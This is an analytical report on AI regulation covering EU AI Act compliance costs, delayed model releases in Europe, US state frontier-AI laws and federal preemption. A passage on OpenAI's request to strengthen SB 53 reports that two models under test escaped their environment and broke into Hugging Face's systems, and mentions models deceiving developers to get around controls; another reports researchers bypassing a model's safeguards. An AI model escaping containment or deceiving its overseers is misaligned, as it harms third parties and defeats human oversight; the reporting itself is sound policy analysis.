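The Commission's impact assessment dates from 2021, when it proposed the AI Act, so it could not have estimated the cost of the duties for general-purpose models, which were added later. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the EU "scrambled to modify its AI Act" for generative models in 2023. The assessment did estimate paperwork costs for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category, at €20,000 to €30,000 for documentation and about €330,000 for a quality management system.

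The Future Society, a non-profit organisation that campaigns for binding AI rules, reused both figures in its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* to estimate compliance costs for general-purpose models. It published the memo in December 2023, as the last round of negotiations approached, and based the estimate on Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft, the strictest text then under discussion. It concluded that compliance would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the investment in a model, and used this result to recommend tougher requirements than the negotiators were considering.

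For a model trained with 10^24 operations, The Future Society assumed in the memo that five additional employees would spend three months on internal testing at San Francisco salaries, which costs €362,500. Outside evaluation costs about €101,000, assuming the model fails the first round and needs a second. Documentation and quality management add €360,000. With each tenfold increase in computation, internal testing takes a third longer and outside evaluation becomes more expensive, but the cost of documentation stays the same. The Future Society then divided the total by the combined cost of chips and other hardware, a year's salaries and electricity.

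| Training computation (operations) | Investment | Compliance cost (sum of the memo's items) | Share according to The Future Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | €457 million | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

From the first row to the last, investment rises 33-fold and the compliance cost 1.7-fold.

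Dividing by the full price of the hardware keeps the percentages low, because a company can use the same chips for several models. If each model bears a quarter of the hardware cost, the share rises from 0.07% to 0.26% at 10^26 operations and from 1.34% to about 1.8% at 10^24. The free-entry formula suggests that even a 1.8% increase in fixed cost would lower n + 1, the number of firms plus one, by about 0.9%. The Future Society's conclusion that the costs are negligible for large developers still holds, and would hold even if the hours were wrong by a factor of ten.

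More seriously, the memo estimated the cost of a different law. Article 28b applied to all foundation models, an earlier name for roughly the same category, whereas the final Act reserves the systemic-risk duties for models above 10^25 operations. A developer at 10^24, in the row with the highest percentage, now avoids most of the testing. But the memo also left out the costs of a copyright policy, incident reporting, delay and fines. For the company with a turnover of €20 billion, a one-in-400 chance of the maximum fine has an expected cost of €1.5 million, about as much as all the compliance work for its largest model. The cost of the Act since August 2026 therefore depends heavily on how the Commission uses its powers, which nobody could have estimated in 2023.

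The percentages probably understate the burden on a small entrant. The Future Society assumed a labour cost of €41 million at every scale, based on half of OpenAI's staff costs in 2022. An entrant with a tenth of that payroll would invest about €23 million in a model of 10^24 operations, and the same compliance bill under Article 28b would have come to 3.5% of that investment. A risk report is a fixed cost, so a company with fewer sales also pays more per sale. A European entrant could lower the bill by paying European salaries, which are a half to a third of those in San Francisco according to the memo, but the 10^25 threshold would save it more because its model would fall below it.

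The maximum fine is also proportionally larger for small companies, because €15 million exceeds 3% of turnover for any company with less than €500 million in turnover. A start-up with a turnover of €30 million could be fined half a year's revenue, although the Commission may set a lower fine.

### How often companies have delayed models

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), is the most detailed count of delayed models. It covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of the models in the EU and 7% in the UK, compared with their US releases.

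That makes 68 cases, apparently counting a model twice if its developer held it back in both places. GovAI tentatively judged regulation to be the primary cause in 56 of them, or 82%. In nine others the main cause was unrelated to regulation, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies had trained on personal data, and it seemed to affect images, audio and live video more than text. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act, or any law other than data protection law, had caused a delay.

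Judging by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one ranking, EU users had to wait for the best available model only once, and UK users never did. The wait came in the spring of 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus led the ranking but its web app reached the EU 71 days after the US. European developers could use the model through Anthropic's API from the day it became available in the US.

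Whatever delayed Claude 3 Opus concerned the consumer service, because a law that forbade the model would have held up both versions. Data protection is a plausible cause, since the public types personal information into the service. The AI Act couldn't plausibly have caused the delay, because its duties for models didn't apply until more than a year later.

Meta, which has at times excluded EU users in the licences of its open-weight models, held back the largest share of its releases, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. The average for the other three companies must be below 11% in the EU. Meta can train on users' posts from its large social networks, which exposes it to the part of data protection law that causes the most trouble. It also earns most of its money from advertising, so it may lose fewer sales from a delay. A similar explanation that GovAI considers for the decline in delays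 over time is that companies that once did mainly research now have lawyers who know the rules and a commercial reason to sell everywhere. Regulators had also clarified how data protection law applies to language models. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in either market.

### How well the study supports its explanation

The study's dates are much more reliable than its explanations for the delays. GovAI relied on public sources to judge why a model came late, and often the only public explanation is the company's own. A company has reasons to blame regulation, since doing so can hide a shortage of chips or an unfinished translation and may persuade lawmakers to relax the rules. Other companies may describe a legal problem as a matter of product readiness to avoid drawing a regulator's attention. The study has not gone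 through formal peer review.

The study covers 375 releases in two markets, or 750 possible delays. It attributes 56 delays (7.5%) to regulation. If half of those attributions were wrong, the figure would still be 3.7%. However, the 56 delays are not independent, because one dispute with a regulator can hold up several models from the same company.

The comparison with the UK is more informative because it doesn't depend on companies' explanations. The UK kept most of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) after leaving, so the two markets have broadly similar privacy laws, yet they differ by about 15 releases. GovAI attributes this to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on how the law applies to training and deployment. If that is right, assessing only the text of a law would miss much of its effect on availability. But the EU also has laws that the UK doesn't.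 Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, notes that technology companies also blame delays on the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms treat competitors and users. It is therefore uncertain how much of the gap is due to privacy enforcement alone.

The count would miss some effects. If a company delayed a model everywhere while it satisfied European rules, Americans and Europeans would get it on the same day and the study would record no delay. A model released on time in Europe but with a feature removed might not count as a delay either. The four companies in the study are among the world's largest developers, so their behaviour is weak evidence of whether a small one would enter the European market.

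Press reports went further than the evidence. Markeviciute begins her article by claiming that data protection rules are stalling AI adoption, but GovAI looked at release dates and did not measure how many people or businesses used the models. Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, described the finding more accurately. The data still can't rule out that the AI Act also delays releases, because they cover only ten months in which the duties for models applied, and none in which the Commission could enforce them. They do suggest that a reporting duty that the Commission could not enforce did not keep these companies' models out of Europe.

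The EU has begun to respond to complaints about its data rules. In July 2026 the European Parliament was considering the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would make it easier to use data for AI development. The EU was also reviewing its copyright rules, and Markeviciute warns that strict new protection for authors could delay model releases again.

### Altman's threat and what OpenAI did next

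In May 2023, while the European Parliament was working on its version of the Act, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told reporters in London that the company would try to comply and would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Within days he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. He was evidently not opposed to regulation as such, since OpenAI was openly advocating licences for powerful models that year, according to CSIS.

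OpenAI stayed in the EU and signed the Code of Practice in July 2025. Its *The next chapter for AI in the EU* describes infrastructure projects in Germany and Norway and plans to extend its work with European governments in 2026. The company has also kept asking for lighter rules, and in its *EU Economic Blueprint* (2026) it welcomes the Commission's steps to ease compliance timelines. When the Commission placed ChatGPT's search service under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms, OpenAI said it was preparing to comply, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU* (2026).

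That law's strictest tier covers services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. If one in fifty of those 45 million users paid $20 a month, OpenAI would earn $216 million a year from them, which gives an idea of what withdrawal would cost. The Future Society's highest estimate of compliance costs is €1.4 million per model. Even if the actual cost were ten times that and OpenAI released several large models a year, leaving would fail the relocation test as long as the company could legally and technically comply.

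Altman's threat to withdraw may not have been a bluff. He made it conditional on OpenAI being unable to comply, and OpenAI could comply with the final Act. The threat may also have helped to soften the law. It is good evidence of what OpenAI wanted from legislators in 2023, but not of what it would have done under a stricter law. OpenAI's later conduct shows only that the law as adopted did not drive it out.

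OpenAI has repeatedly delayed individual products in the EU. In February 2025 it extended Operator, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser, to the UK and several other countries but not to the EU, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches in Europe and more countries* (2025). EU customers could use it by 13 March, about seven weeks after its US launch. A delay like this costs a company a few weeks of sales in one region, while withdrawal costs it all future sales there, so legal uncertainty is more likely to lead companies to release products late than to leave.

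### Since the Commission gained its powers

OpenAI's next agent, dots, followed a similar pattern after August 2026. OpenAI launched the agent, which has its own virtual computer, in late September and opened it to subscribers across Europe on 2 December, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026). European customers on the expensive Pro plan had waited about two months, but those on the cheaper Plus plan got dots on the same day as American Plus subscribers. A purchasing feature, ChatGPT Wallet, remained limited to the US.

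Neither PYMNTS nor RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) gives OpenAI's reason for the delay. The December expansion also covered the UK and Switzerland, where the AI Act doesn't apply, so the Act alone probably doesn't explain the delay. A company may still find it convenient to treat the whole region as one market and wait until it can launch in the strictest country. The delay was also not much longer than Operator's, which came before the Act's duties for models applied. One product is too little evidence to judge whether the Commission's new powers matter, but there is little reason to think they caused this delay.

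Some of the most capable models have reached only a few customers anywhere. In May 2026 Anthropic was limiting Claude Mythos to selected partners, and the Commission had met the company four or five times without obtaining access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its own restricted model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. The developers chose these restrictions for security reasons and applied them to Americans too. GovAI suggests that US national-security concerns may now limit European access more than European regulation does, citing the US export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos.

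By November 2026 the Commission was using its mildest power, which is to request information. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Future Society and other groups urged EU leaders to use evaluations, fines and the removal of models from the market if necessary. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers report, since the most demanding duties depend on the developers' own declarations.

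Compliance has been incomplete even where anyone can check it. When enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab had assessed 39 public summaries of training data and found 20 still missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). Several of the published ones were hard to find. A missing summary doesn't by itself prove a breach, but the pattern resembles what Lancieri and colleagues call partial evasion, in which some companies keep selling without fully complying. Developers have little reason to withdraw from a market if they can stay in it this way. Stricter enforcement could change this. A count like GovAI's for 2027 would test whether it does better than one that ends in May 2026.

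### Prices in Europe and the United States

Regulation could also affect what Europeans pay. GovAI studied release dates and The Future Society studied costs, so neither shows whether Europeans pay different prices. Costs on the scale of The Future Society's estimate would add very little to each customer's bill. RTTNews reports that ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers. If OpenAI divided the €1.4 million compliance cost of a very large model among them, each would make a one-time payment of about 1.4 cents. If it charged only Europeans, and they made up a tenth of subscribers, each would pay about 14 cents. Because the cost is fixed, OpenAI would have no short-run reason to change its price.

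Subscription prices in Europe and the US need to be compared before tax, because European consumer prices normally include value-added tax (VAT), while American prices usually exclude sales tax. At a VAT rate of 20%, a developer earns the same from a subscription advertised at the equivalent of $24 in Europe as from one advertised at $20 in the US.

Data protection rules could affect prices more visibly, because some ways of complying add a cost to every request. OpenAI offers eligible business customers the option to store their data in Europe and, for some services, to process it there. This requires computing capacity in Europe, where electricity or servers may be more expensive. Developers can pass this cost on to the customers who choose the option without raising prices for others.

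## California, New York and Illinois: predicted departures and what followed

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in or near San Francisco. When the EU regulates these companies, it risks getting their products late. California could also lose payrolls, research groups and tax revenue, so relocation was a central argument when its legislature first tried to regulate frontier models in 2024.

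### The argument over SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) reports that developers would have had to test these models, limit any significant risks they found, keep a written safety plan and be able to shut a model down completely. An outside auditor would have checked their compliance every year, and the state's attorney general could have sued them. The bill also placed duties on auditors and on companies that rent out computing power, according to CSIS.

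OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener, arguing mainly that AI risks are a matter of national security and should be handled by the federal government. It also predicted that the bill would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state", and endorsed a warning by Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from California, that companies might incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California".

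These three predictions concern people, legal seats and products, and any of them could come true without the others. OpenAI didn't say it would do any of these things itself, so its letter was a forecast of how others would behave. Legislators could easily have taken it as a threat, though, because it came from one of San Francisco's best-known companies.

Wiener called the idea of companies fleeing a "tired argument", Brice reports, because the bill would apply to any business offering its services to Californians, wherever it had its headquarters. If so, reincorporating in Texas wouldn't have helped. Withholding models from California, the other possibility Lofgren raised, would have avoided the duties. But about one in nine Americans lives there, so a developer with $10 billion in annual US sales, spread evenly across the population, would have given up more than $1 billion in sales a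 year to avoid writing a safety plan and hiring an auditor. Fear of lawsuits might still have led a developer to withhold its models, because nobody knew how large the damages could be.

Besides writing a letter, OpenAI paused an expansion of its San Francisco offices because of uncertainty about regulation, according to The Digital Insider's *OpenAI warns California's AI bill threatens US innovation*. A pause costs more than a press statement, but a company can easily reverse it once the bill fails.

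Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, so nobody had to decide whether to leave over it. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener called the veto a setback for the oversight of "massive corporations". The later state laws are much lighter, so the absence of departures under them can't refute what OpenAI and Lofgren predicted. CSIS also finds that across the states, the heaviest proposals failed and more modest ones became law. The record therefore shows only how developers respond to mild rules.

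### What the three laws require

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and Wiener wrote a new bill based on their report. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Frontier developers must publish a short report with every new model, including its release date, languages and intended uses. They must also report serious incidents and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

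The heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, defined as those whose gross revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also summarise their risk assessments with each new model. Normally every three months, they send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from using their models internally.

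Developers decide what the framework contains. The law sets no particular standard, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). It is a reporting rule because no official has to approve a model before its release, but a company can also be fined for breaking its own published promises.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) follow the same design, but Illinois adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. According to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*, the Illinois law applies when a company develops, deploys or operates a frontier model even partly in the state. A developer would therefore have to end both its work and its sales in Illinois to avoid the law.

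| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Revenue above which the main duties apply | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
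| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Yearly |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | Civil penalties, including $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement |

The disclosure statement in the last row is a yearly filing in which a developer names its owners, addresses and contacts, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology vendor.

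### What a revenue line does

California's legislators first added a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained at the time. They then raised it to $500 million to meet industry objections.

SB 53's revenue threshold protects entrants better than the training-cost threshold in SB 1047. Suppose a start-up raises $2 billion from investors and spends $200 million training its first model. SB 1047 would have covered it in full. Under SB 53, it owes the state only the short report, incident reports and honest statements until its sales exceed $500 million. The drawback is that a company with little revenue can produce a very capable model. The California Legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

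A company with annual sales just below the $500 million line has a reason to stay there. Suppose, for illustration, that the heavier duties cost $2 million a year and the company keeps 20% of each extra dollar of sales as profit. It would need $10 million in extra sales to cover that cost, so it would rather hold its sales at $500 million than finish the year between $500 million and $510 million. A company whose revenue doubles every year has only about a 3% chance of ever reporting a yearly total in that range. If audits raised the cost to $10 million, the range would extend to $550 million and the chance would rise to about 14%. Even then, most fast-growing developers would pass the line without slowing down.

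A company couldn't get under the revenue threshold by splitting up, because the law adds up the revenue of all businesses under common control. For the same reason, a small developer bought by a large company takes on the heavier duties by the start of the next year, but one that sells a minority stake and stays independent does not. The threshold may also change, because from 2027 the state's Department of Technology will recommend each year whether the legislature should revise the definitions.

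### Do the rules favour incumbents?

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. According to SoylentNews' *Here's why Anthropic and OpenAI are on board with Illinois safety testing*, their support suggests that large developers may benefit from rules they can meet easily but smaller competitors can't. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, called the audits an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers (Shaw Local, *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, 2026).

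The usual reply is that these laws write into law what leading developers already do. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez made this point about Illinois, and California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. SB 53 also accepts a system card, the technical document developers commonly publish with a new model, as the required report.

This reply shows that the burden on incumbents is small, but it doesn't rebut the charge of favouritism. If incumbents already do the work, the law costs them almost nothing, and any new cost falls on companies that don't yet do it. The revenue threshold protects small entrants. Kudon's start-ups wouldn't need an auditor until they had more than $500 million in revenue, by which time they could afford a legal team.

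Large businesses new to frontier models, such as a chip maker that decides to train its own, are the most likely to face a new cost. Their revenue from other products would count towards the $500 million threshold, so the full duties would apply from their first frontier model. A company that can pay for such a training run is unlikely to abandon it to avoid the cost of a framework and an audit.

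The laws could still affect small companies indirectly if corporate customers began to expect a published framework from every supplier, or if legislators later lowered the threshold for coverage. Not all large technology companies support these laws. Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and Apple, opposed the Illinois bill, and its chief executive complained that companies would have to expose sensitive systems to "untested auditors". Another possible reason OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill is that rules they find acceptable in several states may keep worse ones from passing.

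### Did anyone leave?

SB 53 has applied since January 2026, but the New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect, so the evidence comes from one law over less than a year. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have kept their headquarters in the San Francisco Bay Area. None has announced that it will move its research elsewhere or stop selling to Californians because of the law. If a developer had blocked its chatbot across the state, millions of users would have noticed.

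xAI, which Elon Musk founded in the Bay Area, comes closest to a departure. In February 2026 it became part of his rocket company SpaceX, which has its headquarters in Texas. But Musk had announced SpaceX's move in July 2024, more than a year before SB 53, citing a California law about what schools tell parents. A month later he publicly supported SB 1047. Someone who compared only the addresses of covered developers before and after SB 53 might therefore attribute xAI's move to a type of law that Musk had supported.

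If OpenAI had left California, it would have been an even more misleading example. In September 2025, the month Newsom signed SB 53, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving the state because they were worried about the company's restructuring. A non-profit controlled OpenAI, which wanted to give investors conventional shares. California's attorney general, who supervises charities, could have gone to court to stop the restructuring. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave. In October, the attorney general let the restructuring proceed and said the company had committed to staying in California.

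If the talks had failed and OpenAI had left that autumn, its departure would have come a few weeks after SB 53 and seemed to confirm what OpenAI had predicted about SB 1047. To establish a motive, an analyst would need to know when the company began planning the move and whether moving would have freed it from the rule. Comparing covered developers with similar companies that the law doesn't cover would also help. If software companies that train no frontier models were leaving at the same rate, AI regulation would be an unlikely cause. However, there are so few covered developers that this comparison can only support a judgement about individual cases.

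### Taxes, housing and electricity

California gives companies other reasons to leave, and some involve far more money than SB 53. The state taxes corporate profits at 8.84%, while Texas has no corporate income tax. Moving a headquarters saves less than the difference in rates suggests, though, because California taxes a multistate company's profits in proportion to the share of its sales made in the state, much as a market-access rule applies to any company that sells there.

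Personal income tax depends mainly on where people live and work. California's top rate is 13.3%, and Texas has no personal income tax. If 1,000 researchers each pay California $50,000 a year, moving to Texas would save them a total of $50 million a year. SB 53 fines are capped at $1 million per violation, so a developer would have to be fined for at least 50 violations a year to lose as much, and it would still face those fines after moving if it kept selling in California. High rents add to the difference because employers have to offer higher salaries to attract people.

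Electricity matters most in deciding where to build data centres. xAI opened its first large data centre in Memphis in 2024, and OpenAI chose Abilene in Texas for the first site of Stargate, its data-centre programme, before California had any frontier AI law. Cheap power, available land and a quick connection to the grid can explain both choices. SB 53 can't explain them, because training runs count toward its threshold wherever they take place.

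### How the laws spread

Two law firms disagree about how consistent the state laws are. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an "emerging patchwork" of state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and says they have set a national standard in practice, because developers offer their models in these states as well as everywhere else.

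Both descriptions are defensible, because the cost of differing rules depends on whether a company can satisfy them all together. A developer that reports every serious incident within 72 hours, and the most dangerous ones within 24, meets all three deadlines. It can also use one framework in all three states with small changes. If writing the framework costs $1 million and adapting it for each further state costs $50,000 (again invented figures), covering ten states costs $1.45 million, compared with $10 million for ten separate frameworks. Costs would rise much faster if one state required what another forbade, because the developer would then need separate products.

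Rules of this kind spread partly because companies ask for them. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company was promoting similar laws in other states, apparently to avoid complying with very different ones. Shaw Local likewise attributes the Illinois bill partly to industry lobbyists who wanted a common standard. This is an unusual form of the California effect, because companies themselves encouraged the copying.

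Compatible rules still have a drawback for developers. If a company follows the strictest version everywhere, one state that adopts a stricter rule can raise the company's compliance costs nationwide. This helps explain why the next proposal divided the industry.

### Massachusetts and the 120-day reviews

In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate passed an economic development bill with a section on frontier models (Massachusetts Senate, *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI*, 2026). Leading developers would have to let independent organisations evaluate their models for catastrophic risk at least once every 120 days. According to Ryan's *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (2026), the findings would be public, but the state couldn't use them to stop a model. As of 20 August, the House and Governor Maura Healey still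 had to agree to the section.

The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own framework and made the required disclosures, while the Massachusetts evaluators would examine how dangerous the model is, whatever the developer's framework says. OpenAI's Donnie Fowler compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and putting it back together.

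Anthropic called the proposal the country's "clearest and strongest AI legislation". OpenAI opposed it and asked states to follow Illinois instead. Google also opposed it, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. The three companies build competing products and would have the same duties, so the size of the burden alone doesn't explain their disagreement. Anthropic may have expected the reviews to cost it less, or valued their effect on safety more.

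OpenAI warned that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could help prevent the disasters legislators feared. The reported terms don't require a developer to wait for a review before releasing a model, so any delay would have to be indirect. For instance, evaluators might need help from the staff who are preparing a launch, or a developer might hold a model back if it expected a damaging public report a few weeks after release. Ryan's account of the dispute includes threats of confusion and delay but no threats to leave, perhaps because neither OpenAI nor Google has its headquarters in Massachusetts.

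### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

In August 2026 OpenAI became the first major developer to request changes to SB 53, asking for the law to cover more, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Its proposal would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for signs of serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger protection against models that circumvent a developer's own internal controls.

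The request followed an incident in July, when two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident although SB 53 did not require it to. Most kinds of reportable incident under the law involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. The remaining kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk.

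The gap resulted partly from bargaining over the bill. The Assembly committee's analysis lists changes made in 2025 to satisfy opponents, including one that limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. Opponents also persuaded legislators to remove independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and to cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Industry objections had therefore changed the law before any company had to decide whether to leave because of it.

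OpenAI would be unlikely to ask California to add to such duties if it expected to leave the state over them. But the request is weak evidence that the company has completely reversed its 2024 position, because its proposed definition is narrow, the request came just after its own models had caused an embarrassing breach, and the new duty would also apply to its competitors.

### Do governments undercut each other?

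A wider version of the relocation argument is that governments will weaken their rules to attract or keep AI developers. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) examines this concern between nations, and uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri argues that if every country acts on this belief, they all become less safe and none gains a lasting advantage.

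Abiri is answering claims like those OpenAI and Google submitted to the US government in March 2025, when it consulted on an AI plan. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google said policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. Both companies were arguing for policies that would benefit them, and the existence of a race doesn't show how much any particular rule slows a developer down.

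Abiri argues that deregulating would give a country only a brief lead, because the performance gap between US and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. This is reasonable evidence that leads are short, but it doesn't show that regulation does little harm to competitiveness. If competitors are only months apart, even a short delay could lose a country its lead. He also argues that investment flows towards regulated markets, but that may be because rich countries have both more investment and more regulation. His better evidence is a review which found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness, although a factory is harder to move than a training run.

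If Abiri is right that deregulation brings no lasting advantage, a well-informed government would gain nothing from adopting weaker rules than its neighbours. He suggests governments might do so anyway because companies want less oversight and politicians want a simple story about a race. On his account, there would be political pressure for weaker rules even where no developer would move.

The American states offer a partial test of whether governments undercut each other's AI rules, because moving between states is much easier than moving between countries. After California passed SB 53, New York adopted similar duties, Illinois added audits, and the Massachusetts Senate voted for more frequent and more thorough reviews. If the states were undercutting each other, New York and Illinois would have responded with weaker laws or none. In September 2026 the sponsors of the three enacted laws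 jointly asked AI companies to agree on an independently verified pace of development, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*.

One reason may be that these states had little to lose. Most of the cost of an Illinois audit falls on companies in California, while Illinois legislators get the credit for protecting residents. California, which has the most developers to lose, removed mandatory audits from its bill. This is consistent with legislators wanting to keep local employers, although New York dropped a similar requirement with far fewer headquarters at stake. Massachusetts also wants to build an AI industry, but the companies it hopes to attract are mostly start-ups, and the reviews are aimed at the largest developers.

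Montana comes closer to undercutting these states. Its 2025 "right to compute" law limits Montana's power to restrict the use of computing. The law might attract a data centre, but a developer that serves Californians would still have to meet California's requirements.

The strongest pressure on states to weaken their rules has come from the federal government. CSIS reports that President Trump's July 2025 AI plan proposed limiting federal AI funding for states with burdensome AI laws, and that his December 2025 order set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. Congress also considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation but dropped it. Supporters of the ban warned that without it the United States would lose the race to China. The competition Abiri describes has therefore affected states mainly by giving federal politicians an argument for overriding state laws.

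### Federal preemption

A federal law could preempt the state laws, so that states could no longer enforce them. California's SB 53 similarly bars the state's cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that would let the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test models, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced a separate bipartisan safety bill, the FRONTIER Act, in the House in July.

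Anthropic was circulating its own draft federal bill, which leaked in October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would preempt state rules on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting. Those categories cover the main duties in SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and the reviews in Massachusetts that Anthropic had praised two months earlier. The draft is compatible with Anthropic's support for strict state laws, which it had backed in the absence of a federal standard. But critics argued that the proposed standard was too weak, because evaluators could certify themselves and the government would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. Anthropic said its wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

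Preemption would save developers the cost of adapting their reports for each state and would end the strictest state's influence over the whole country. It would also remove any reason to move from California to Texas to avoid frontier AI rules, because the same law would apply in both. As of October 2026, Congress had passed none of these proposals. Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate, which suggested he wouldn't sign new AI rules even if Congress passed them.

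## The US licence requirement of June 2026 and the withdrawal of two Anthropic models

The European and state laws described so far let a developer release a model without anyone's permission, but in June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreigners access to two models already in use. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users within hours.

### Eighteen days

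Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, has extra safeguards that block many requests related to cybersecurity. Mythos 5 went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that a week before the release, the White House had set up a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models before release and had disclaimed mandatory licensing.

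Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the accounts of both parties to the dispute. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the method could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities in the company's later tests.

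Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. It required a licence to provide either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Willison (2026) describes running a script that sent Fable 5 a message every minute and stopped getting replies at 9:59 pm.

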